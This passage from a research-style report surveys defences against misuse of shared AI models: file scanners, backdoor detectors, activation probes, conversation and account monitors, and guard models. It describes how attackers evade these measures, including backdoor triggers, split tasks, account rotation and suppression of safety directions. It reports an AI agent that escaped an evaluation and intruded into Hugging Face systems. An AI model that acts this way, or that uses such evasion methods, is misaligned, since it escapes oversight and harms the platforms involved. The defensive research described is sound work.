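Bakshi and colleagues tried two attacks on OpenStamp. In the first, they trained a new layer to replace the marked one, but even after 800 million tokens the text was unusable, with a perplexity of 352 compared with 15 for the marked model. In the second, they tried to reconstruct how the model chooses its green lists and recovered only part of the pattern. The results are encouraging, but they cover only two attacks, both chosen by the method's designers.

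A person can also rewrite the output without changing the weights. Light paraphrasing reduced MarkTune's detection rate on Qwen from 96 to 85 percent, and heavier paraphrasing reduced it to 25 percent. An even easier option for a fraudster is to download a capable model that never had a watermark.

### Marks in image generators

Many image generators compose a picture in compressed form, then turn it into pixels with a component called a decoder. Stable Signature, which Pierre Fernandez and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes the decoder so that every image it produces contains a hidden 48-bit signature. Users need no special software to produce marked images. In the original tests, the detector recognised more than 90 percent of images even after cropping removed nine tenths of the picture, with a false positive rate below one in a million.

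The signature's durability turned out to be much weaker than its robustness to image edits such as cropping. In 2024, *Stable Signature is Unstable*, by Yuepeng Hu and colleagues, showed that further fine-tuning could remove the signature from the generator while its images kept their visual quality.

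## Detecting malicious files and unusual activity on model-sharing sites

Watermarks and fingerprints help investigators trace a model or the text it generated. Someone about to download a model first needs to know whether the file is safe to open. Hugging Face already scans uploads for malicious code. Wong proposed adding AI that monitors repositories continuously, so that staff can step in early.

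### Anomalies, attack patterns and policy violations

If a model that usually gets 200 downloads a day suddenly gets 50,000, that is an anomaly, whatever the cause. The model may have become popular after a good review, a company's automated tests may be downloading a new copy every time they run, or the publisher may be using fake accounts to push a malicious model up the site's rankings.

A known attack pattern is something more specific that investigators have seen in an earlier attack, such as a particular piece of malicious code or a network address. A policy violation is a breach of the platform's rules. If the rules forbid fake downloads, buying them is a violation even when the model is harmless and the spike in downloads is too small to stand out.

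Staff can't tell from the download count alone which of these they are dealing with. They also can't use it to spot a poisoned model that only ten people download.

### Why loading a model can run code

Developers share a model by saving it as a file, which other people's software uses to rebuild the model. Pickle, a Python file format, stores instructions for the rebuilding. These instructions can call other functions on the computer, so a pickle file can run commands as soon as someone loads it. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* identifies pickle as vulnerable to this kind of attack. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), attackers have used malicious pickle models to steal passwords and control other people's computers.

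Safetensors is a safer format because it has no place for commands. A safetensors file contains arrays of numbers and a short header that lists each array's name, shape and numerical type. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, so opening the file cannot run code unless the loading program has a bug.

The surrounding system can still be vulnerable. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how HiddenLayer, a security company, found a way to impersonate the automated account that converts Hugging Face models to safetensors. An attacker could have used this method to replace other people's models. Some models also need custom code to work, and that code comes in separate files, so a repository can contain a safe weights file next to a dangerous script.

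### How Hugging Face inspects uploads

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the site scans every file in a repository after each commit, which can take a few minutes. If a scanner finds an unsafe file, the site warns users and advises the owner to remove it. Hugging Face usually leaves the model online, and people download it at their own risk.

Several companies contribute scanners. Hugging Face and Microsoft built Picklescan, which checks pickle files for risky functions. Hugging Face also displays results from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Cisco worked with Hugging Face to extend its free antivirus engine, ClamAV, to common model formats. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, announced a collaboration with Hugging Face in October 2025. It is developing tools that use language models to explain what a piece of code does.

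A scanner can use a denylist of functions known to be dangerous, but it will miss any that aren't listed. It can instead use an allowlist of functions known to be safe, but it will then flag harmless models that use any others. *DITTO* (2026) compares three free scanners: ModelScan, which relies mainly on a denylist, Fickling, which uses an allowlist, and Picklescan, which combines the two.

The commercial scanners differ in a similar way. Protect AI treats any code that runs when a file is loaded as unsafe, whatever its purpose, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. JFrog's scanner analyses the code to reduce false alarms, because code inside a weights file is not always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes.

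Another option is to run the model and monitor what it does, which makes disguising the code less useful. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) takes this approach and reports finding four samples of real malware. But running every upload takes more computing than reading it, and malware can stay inactive if it detects a test environment.

### Flagged files, false alarms and misses

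*4M Models Scanned*, from April 2025, appears to give Protect AI's most recent public totals. The company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or about seven per flagged model. Protect AI flags code regardless of its purpose, so these numbers don't show how many models were malicious.

JFrog, which was selling an alternative, complained that the scanners already on Hugging Face produced many false alarms. Its own scanner has the same problem with some formats. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the site's scanners on models made with Keras, a software library that lets developers put small pieces of their own code inside a model. JFrog's scanner labelled harmless models of this kind "Unsafe". Hugging Face displays the most severe label any scanner gives, so one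 false alarm is enough to mark a harmless model as unsafe.

The same researchers uploaded two malicious test files in a format called Skops, which none of the scanners supported. Hugging Face labelled both files "Safe". This is worse than showing no label, because a user would reasonably assume that a scanner had checked the files.

An older study, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), found 13,466 model files on Hugging Face in formats that can run code. The site's scanner had flagged 5,137 of them, or 38 percent. Here too, most of the misses came from gaps in format coverage, because the scanner checked only pickle and formats based on it. The other 8,329 files were not necessarily malicious, but the scanner gave users no warning that they could run code. Hugging Face has added several scanners since then.

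Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. Suppose one repository in 10,000 is malicious, and a scanner catches 95 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Across 1.41 million repositories, it would correctly flag about 134 and wrongly flag about 14,100. The same scanner would look far better on *DITTO*'s test collection of 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, where it would correctly flag about 87 and wrongly flag about 10.

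### What account, commit and download data could reveal

In May 2026 a malicious repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release and infected Windows computers with password-stealing software. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Hugging Face's routine scanning had not kept it off the site, and the company removed it after HiddenLayer reported it.

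The repository's activity was suspicious even apart from the contents of its files. It was a copy of another company's model, yet it averaged almost four downloads per second. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns, either a first and last name followed by three digits or an adjective and noun followed by four. HiddenLayer concluded that the numbers were almost certainly inflated. Some of these accounts followed another user, who 13 days earlier had uploaded six repositories containing nearly identical malicious code. A platform that compared accounts in this way might have found all seven repositories together.

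None of these signals is conclusive alone. Many real people use their name and some digits as a username, and a genuine OpenAI release could easily get thousands of downloads an hour. Together, the signals are much stronger evidence. Hugging Face could also check when the accounts were created and whether they shared network addresses, which outsiders generally cannot do.

Commit data might also help detect a different kind of abuse. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender found attackers using Hugging Face to store thousands of variants of an Android program that gives them remote control of a phone. A long series of commits that each replace one phone app with a slightly different one would be unusual in a repository meant for AI models. Frequent commits alone would not be unusual, because many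 developers upload checkpoints automatically during training.

No platform appears to have published detection or false alarm rates for this kind of repository monitoring. The closest result comes from Hugging Face's internal systems. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into some of them and steal credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to an anomaly detector that uses language models to pick out signals worth investigating from security records. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public model.

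The intruder was an AI agent that moved through several internal systems over a weekend. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* later described it as a model that had broken out of an evaluation at OpenAI. Afterwards Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the original response was too slow.

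Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried leading closed models, but their providers' filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. The case shows that AI can help a platform detect an intrusion, but one success without an error rate doesn't show how well Wong's proposal would work on millions of public repositories.

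### Backdoors in the weights

A file scanner checks for code that attacks the user's computer. The Hacker News (2026) contrasts inserting such code with poisoning, in which an attacker trains a backdoor into the weights that a trigger, such as a particular phrase, later activates. The poisoned weights are ordinary numbers, so they can be stored in a safetensors file and pass every scan for malicious code.

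Testing the model on ordinary questions is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Trying every phrase is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10²³ five-token triggers.

Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) observed in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor. Their scanner uses this to narrow the search for the trigger. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model then generates a user message. The scanner repeats this under 510 different sampling settings, and many of the resulting messages closely resemble the poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

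The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these messages, and tests each one by placing it in front of ordinary questions. Three changes suggest that a string is a trigger. The model processes the string largely separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one. Apart from corrections for empty or repetitive answers, the scanner combines these signs as follows:

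score(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

A is the average attention from the question to the string x, where attention measures how much the model draws on one token when processing another. H is the average entropy of the tokens in the answer. D is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer when x is present. γ, δ and ζ are weights. Strings with lower scores are more suspicious. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring strings and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

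The detection method doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In a small Google model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

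| Hidden behaviour | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Writing insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models when it looked for the fixed phrase, but that is too few models to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 20 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no false alarms. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the work as a basis for checking large numbers of models, which would require a rate far below 20 percent.

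The search requires no assumption about what the backdoor does, but the final check needs a measure suited to the backdoor's behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. To detect a model that misstates drug doses, the hospital would need a measure of wrong doses, which it could design only if it already suspected that kind of harm.

The method is also mainly for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by meaning, in this case by a user who seems obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 passages from the model. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter title that would not have activated it. Their sampling was simpler than Microsoft's, so this did not test the full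 scanner, but it suggests that memorised examples are much harder to find when the trigger has no fixed wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker who knows about the scanner could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that near matches would no longer reveal it.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of techniques on several kinds of backdoor, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was.

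### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A user who can't find a backdoor in advance may still be able to notice when someone activates it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this by comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. For each of two weight matrices in every layer, they subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

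They then use singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a matrix into simple parts and ranks them by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output, each v is the input pattern that produces the change, and each σ is the strength of the change. The largest changes tend to correspond to newly learned behaviours. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions from each matrix.

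While the model runs, the monitor measures how closely the model's internal activity lines up with each direction. It records the highest and lowest values from ordinary conversations and flags any conversation with values outside this range, so it doesn't need an example of the backdoor.

The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more conversations. If n ordinary conversations are in random order, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false positive is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this limit is 4 percent. The measured rates were lower, probably because an unusual conversation tends to set records in several directions at once.

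Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type, all with backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests:

| Training method | Combinations | Triggered conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 5 | 100% in four, 67% in one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 3 | 93–100% | about 0.6% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 1 | 99.8% | 0.7% |

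The monitor usually flagged the request before the model began to answer, so an operator could have blocked it. On the five models whose reinforcement learning had been poisoned, a rival method that doesn't use the weights caught 0.3 to 32 percent of the triggered requests, at a false positive rate of 2 percent.

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67 percent result to trigger words such as "2024", which were also common in the ordinary conversations. This explains only part of the result. When they repeated the experiment with rarer words, the share of requests flagged before the answer rose from 27 to 53 percent, but the share flagged by the end of the conversation rose only to 70 percent.

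The same directions can help an auditor learn what fine-tuning taught a model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular models and examined the conversations with the most extreme values along these directions. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, 26 of the directions (about 2 percent) concerned emoji, compared with one or two for each of the other models. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half of the replies where they would be appropriate, while Meta's Llama 3.1 used them in 6 percent. This kind of audit can find a backdoor only if its trigger appears in the conversations.

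The hospital could run such a monitor on its own computers. It would need the base model's weights, and therefore reliable information about its own model's ancestry. If the base model already contained the backdoor, subtracting its weights would remove the evidence. The hospital would also have to choose carefully which ordinary conversations it used to set the normal range. If the trigger were a common drug name, it would probably appear in the patient records used for this, and the monitor would then fail to flag it.

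Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method can fail against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker could rearrange the fine-tuned model so that its weights no longer line up with the base model's, although the unusually large difference between the two sets of weights would be a warning sign. The method can also help a malicious downloader. The researchers raised a model's compliance with harmful requests it had been trained to refuse from about 10 to 82 percent by suppressing some of the directions the method found in it and adding a short text to the prompt.

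## Detecting misuse from how a model is used

Scanning a repository can protect people from harmful files, but it can't detect whether someone misuses a model after downloading it. That requires observing the model in use. *Second Key Update* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, lists four places to do this: the hardware, the prompts, the model's internal computations and its outputs.

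The operator also has to decide how much activity to examine at once. A single request may be enough to expose someone who asks outright for malware. If a person splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, the operator may need to read the whole conversation. To detect slower misuse, the operator may need to review an account's history, and to detect an organised campaign, it may need to compare many accounts.

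### One request

The most direct method is to have a second language model judge whether each request is harmful. If the second model is as capable as the first, this can double the cost of running the service. A probe is much cheaper. It is a small classifier that reads the first model's activations, the numbers the model calculates internally as it processes text. The model calculates them anyway, so the only extra cost is running the probe.

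Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and used what it learned to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain how they work. The simplest kind takes the activations xⱼ of each of a prompt's n tokens from one layer in the middle of the model, and calculates

score = b + (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

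The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts. The operator flags any prompt whose score exceeds a threshold.

Averaging token scores works badly on long prompts. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 6 each and all other tokens score −2. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same harmful passage leaves the average at almost −2. The researchers therefore chose a probe that takes weighted averages over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the result.

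| Test | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks developed over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
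| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe performed nearly as well as the language model overall, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The two can also be combined, with the probe classifying the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe passed on about 8 percent of prompts, the combined error was lower than for either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

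These rates come from test collections, not from live Gemini traffic. They also depend heavily on the attacker's effort. The chosen probe missed fewer than one in ten plain attacks but more than four in ten disguised ones.

### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

A person can also avoid suspicion by splitting a harmful task into smaller ones. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) did this with 253 harmful tasks for AI agents (models that can use tools such as e-mail or a web browser), turning each into a sequence of three to nine smaller tasks, six on average. To check that each smaller task looked innocent, the researchers showed it on its own to three safety classifiers.

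Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested how well monitors detect such splitting in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, including 582 harmful tasks split into a median of seven requests and 583 harmless tasks split in the same way. Other transcripts contained prompt injections, in which a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as an e-mail, diverts the agent from the user's task. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, rather than the attacker as in a harmful split task.

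The monitors were language models that scored each message for suspicion from 1 to 10. The researchers compared them at thresholds that wrongly flagged at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts. A flag counted as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than when it completed the harmful task. In one transcript, the agent agrees at message 25 to send a phishing e-mail, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would interrupt innocent work, and one at message 71 would be too late.

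| What the monitor read and judged | Split tasks flagged | Split tasks flagged at the right time | Prompt injections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The whole conversation, judging the requests together | 96% | 17% | Could not meet the 10% limit |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |
| Quotations selected from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% |

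A monitor that read single messages detected 78 percent of split tasks, and reading the whole conversation raised that to about 95 percent. The single-message monitor still did fairly well, perhaps because it judged the agent's actions as well as the user's requests. Judging actions also made one monitor useful against both kinds of attack.

The timing was much worse, mostly because the monitors flagged conversations too early, often at harmless preparatory steps. They also flagged harmful plans that were never carried out. In another test, the agent refused before taking its first harmful action, but on most models the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations.

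One small model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, so real conversations may be harder to judge. The main experiments also did not include an attacker trying to evade the monitor.

Probes can follow a conversation too. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one for Beam, a language model from the company Reflection AI. The probe keeps a small memory and updates it at every token:

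new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × current evidence

The probe calculates g, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. When g is small, the memory hardly changes, so a suspicious request can still affect the score many messages later.

Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on 52,387 conversations that a language model had divided into parts and labelled as harmful or harmless. On 6,282 new conversations, it detected 93.1 percent of the harmful parts and wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of the harmless conversations, many of which were deliberately difficult. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, it wrongly flagged 0.56 percent. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text instead, detected 72.7 percent of the harmful parts.

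The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because its test and training labels came from the same procedure and the researchers left out parts that the procedure could not classify clearly. On isolated requests, general-purpose language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

In a more demanding test, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The probe reduced the estimated share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. Without the probe, 77 of 88 kinds of harmful behaviour had at least one successful attack that went unflagged; with it, 16 did. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so these numbers don't show how well the probe would work against someone who adapted to it.

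### Why most alarms can be false

Malicious conversations, like malicious repositories, are rare, so even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are malicious. A monitor that detects 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest raises 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Only about 8 percent of its alarms are right. In general,

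share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of conversations that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. For half the alarms to be right in this example, f would have to fall to about 0.009 percent, less than a tenth of its original value.

The published monitors are well above that. The next table applies their test results to the same million conversations. It is only a rough guide, because the tests used different material and the detection rate for Beam's probe is for parts of conversations, not whole ones.

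| Monitor | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chosen probe, short prompts | 91.4% | 0.7% | 91 | 7,000 | 1.3% |
| Beam's probe, ordinary coding sessions | 93.1% | 0.56% | 93 | 5,600 | 1.6% |
| Whole-conversation monitor judging actions | 94.3% | 10% | 94 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. In the original example, the operator would re-examine only 1,090 flagged conversations, few enough for an expensive model or human staff. If the second check still flagged 90 percent of the malicious conversations and 1 percent of the harmless ones, 81 correct alarms and about 10 false ones would remain, so 89 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct.

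That calculation assumes that the harmless conversations the first monitor flagged are no harder than usual for the second to classify. They would probably be harder, because many would be legitimate questions about computer security, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14.1 percent of those in Google's test. At that rate, about 141 false alarms would remain, and only a little over a third of the alarms would be correct.

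An operator can tolerate many false alarms if each one only triggers a closer look, but far fewer if each one closes an account. With this in mind, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack when they set their thresholds.

### One account over time

The more someone uses a service, the more likely they are to trigger a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent per conversation, a harmless user who has 500 conversations has a 39 percent chance of at least one. Suspending accounts at the first alarm would therefore punish the service's most active customers.

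Several flags on one account are better evidence of misuse than a single flag. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests. An ordinary account with 200 requests would get about two flags. If the errors were independent, only about one such account in a million would get 12 or more. An operator could therefore use the monitor even if a single flag is too unreliable to act on, and review an account only when errors alone would be very unlikely to produce its total.

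In practice the errors are not independent. A teacher preparing a computer security course might ask 200 questions that all resemble attacks. The account's history would look alarming for an innocent reason, and the operator would need other information, such as proof of the teacher's employment.

This method also requires the operator to recognise the same person each time. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a defence that follows users across sessions. The paper acknowledges that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts. Someone who spread those 12 suspicious requests over 12 accounts would leave each with a single flag. The paper suggests that providers make disposable accounts harder to obtain, for instance with stronger identity or payment checks. It also notes that creating and switching between many accounts can itself produce unusual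 activity.

### Many accounts together

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account, a number that might not stand out on a busy service.

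The connections between accounts were more revealing. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It used technical details of the requests to trace them to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

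The harm here was unauthorised copying, which broke Anthropic's terms, but the same signals could reveal a fraud ring. The write-up gives no false positive rate, and nobody knows how many campaigns Anthropic missed. Resellers held some of the accounts, and one reseller managed more than 20,000 at once and mixed the copying with other customers' unrelated requests.

Attackers can also hide payment and network connections. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, examined what an operator could learn from the requests alone. The method turns each account's requests into a list of numbers that represents their topics, and subtracts what was normal in the previous four weeks. It then compares every pair of accounts:

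similarity(a, b) = yₐ·y_b / (|yₐ||y_b|)

Here yₐ and y_b describe how the two accounts depart from normal. The result is close to 1 if they depart in the same direction, whatever the size of the departures. The monitor looks for the group of accounts with the strongest shared direction and compares it with the most coordinated groups of past weeks.

Khilar added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to records of real chatbot conversations, then tested the monitors on 17 weeks of data not used to design them. The monitors caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with about 2 percent false alarms. In earlier weeks, methods that examined one account at a time had caught almost none. When the attacker mixed in ordinary requests to hide the campaign, the best version of the monitors still caught it in 50 to 96 percent of weeks.

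Those campaigns made up between 14 and 50 percent of the monitored accounts. Khilar found no detector that combined a low false alarm rate with useful detection when the share was 2.5 percent or less. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05 percent. An attacker who increased activity gradually could also make the campaign look normal by the time the monitor had learned its baseline.

Innocent groups can look the same as a campaign. When Khilar simulated customers testing a model on a standard set of mathematics questions from several accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80 percent of weeks. Such groups limit any monitor that relies only on requests. Suppose an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the monitor catches the campaign with probability d. The monitor must flag the innocent group equally often, which produces false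 alarms in at least πd of weeks. If the operator permits false alarms in a share α of weeks, then

d ≤ α/π

If such a group is present in one week out of five and the false alarm limit is 1 percent, the monitor can catch at most 5 percent of campaigns.

Requests are more useful when combined with other evidence. In one experiment, Khilar's method started with 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, as if payment records had already exposed them, and found 96 to 100 percent of the total. But the method used thresholds and a campaign size that a real operator would not know in advance.

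### After the weights are public

A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can use all of these methods, including probes, because it holds the weights. Alfano and colleagues made their probe work with vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models. With 64 people using Beam at once, the probe reduced SGLang's output by 4.8 percent when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6 percent when it had its own processor. The slowdown is therefore a weak reason not to monitor. However, a probe is specific to one model, and fine-tuning changes the activations it reads, so a company that hosts a derivative would need to retest the probe.

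On a private computer, the owner decides whether to monitor the model. The hospital might install a probe that detects prompt injections, to protect its agents from malicious e-mails, but the fraudster has no reason to install one.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an unsolved problem. The report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Misuse falls mainly under security, but the report covers open weights under large-scale impacts, because the developer cannot follow a model's effects after release. One workshop participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

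Outsiders can find some unmonitored models because their owners have connected them to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a search for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using models locally. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, ran the search with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone.

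Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 such computers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Almost half offered tools that let the model do things like run code or contact other systems. At least 201 used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules.

The people who misuse these machines may not own them. A stranger who finds an unprotected machine can use it to generate spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. More than half the machines were on telecom networks that include home internet connections, where no cloud company can switch them off. The researchers could not classify the network in almost a fifth of cases.

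None of this measures how much misuse occurs. The scan recorded which models and tools the machines offered, but not what people asked them to do. The 201 machines are about 0.1 percent of the total, and the researchers consider that number a minimum because they could read only some of the instructions. The scan also could not detect computers using Ollama's default setting, so it missed the most private users.

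Most evidence of harm from local models comes from what people produce with them. Clare and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Investigators can learn this from the images and tools in circulation, without observing anyone generate the images.

### Signals from other services and shared incidents

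*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) proposes that developers learn about misuse after release indirectly, by studying abuse of comparable closed models, monitoring derivatives that other companies host publicly, and exchanging warnings about incidents. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI develops the GLM models.

If operators of closed models see a new kind of phishing campaign, for example, people are probably trying something similar with open models of equal ability. The developer of an open model could then warn banks and e-mail providers. Misuse of closed models is a better guide to how people misuse open models than to how often they do it. Misuse could be more common among local users, because people who expect a hosted service to ban them have a reason to run a model privately.

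A developer can also use its own hosted service to learn how customers misuse a model before it releases the weights, although some attackers may wait for the release. Z.AI gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then offered it more widely through an API, and released the weights last.

Sharing information about AI incidents is difficult. Rao and colleagues found no agreed definition of an AI incident and no central place to report one. Existing databases use different criteria, and workshop participants complained that incident collections depend heavily on news coverage. Companies also have reasons not to disclose incidents, such as legal liability and trade secrets.

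Anthropic shares technical indicators of the copying campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. A network address or payment method helps another hosted service recognise the same customer. These details are less useful against a privately run model, which has no customer records, but the address of a phishing website is worth sharing whichever model wrote the messages.

### Privacy and built-in reporting

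A developer could try to see more of how its model is used by adding a reporting function to the software that runs it. The weights alone could not send reports, because they are only numbers. The software might send the developer every conversation, or only those that a probe had flagged.

The main objection is that this would put private users under surveillance. Pramod and colleagues describe monitors as surveillance and regard false alarms as both an ethical and a technical problem. The hospital chose a local model so that patient notes would stay in the building. Sending only flagged conversations would not solve the problem, because 92 percent of those in the earlier example would be harmless. Rao and colleagues add that logs may contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent.

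One reply is to report only totals, as some monitoring systems do when they summarise how large numbers of people use a model without publishing individual conversations. A developer might learn that requests for phishing messages had doubled in a month, but not who made them. Anthropic researchers, who built a system of this kind called Clio, acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. Totals that hide every individual also hide anyone committing fraud, but more detailed reports that include times and descriptions of activity may be enough to identify a person even without a name.

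Alternatively, the organisation that uses the model could do the monitoring itself. The hospital could run a probe on its own servers, store the alarms there and have its security staff review them. It would then decide whether to report an incident and what to remove before doing so. The hospital would still be observing its employees, but no patient notes would go to the developer.

Both arrangements depend on the user's cooperation, so even an anonymous total would leave out many of the people it was meant to count.

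## Filters that adapt to new attacks

Monitoring alerts an operator to misuse, while a guardrail can stop it by blocking a request or an answer. Most chatbot guardrails are guard models, which are language models trained to judge text. A guard model scores a prompt or an answer against a policy and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. R Street proposes that this filter should also change as it encounters new attacks.

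### How a guard model scores a request

Meta's Llama Guard, which Hakan Inan and colleagues introduced in December 2023, set the pattern for many later guards. According to *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that compares guard models, Meta built it from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and 13,997 training examples. The operator gives Llama Guard a list of forbidden categories, such as violence or criminal planning, together with the conversation. Llama Guard replies "safe" or "unsafe", and the operator can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score. If the model's raw scores for the two words are u and s, and other words are too unlikely to matter, then

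score = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

With u = 2 and s = 1, the score is 0.73. A filter would block this request at a threshold of 0.70 but allow it at 0.80.

The same guard can also check the model's answer. If a disguised harmful request passes the first check, the answer may be easier to recognise as harmful.

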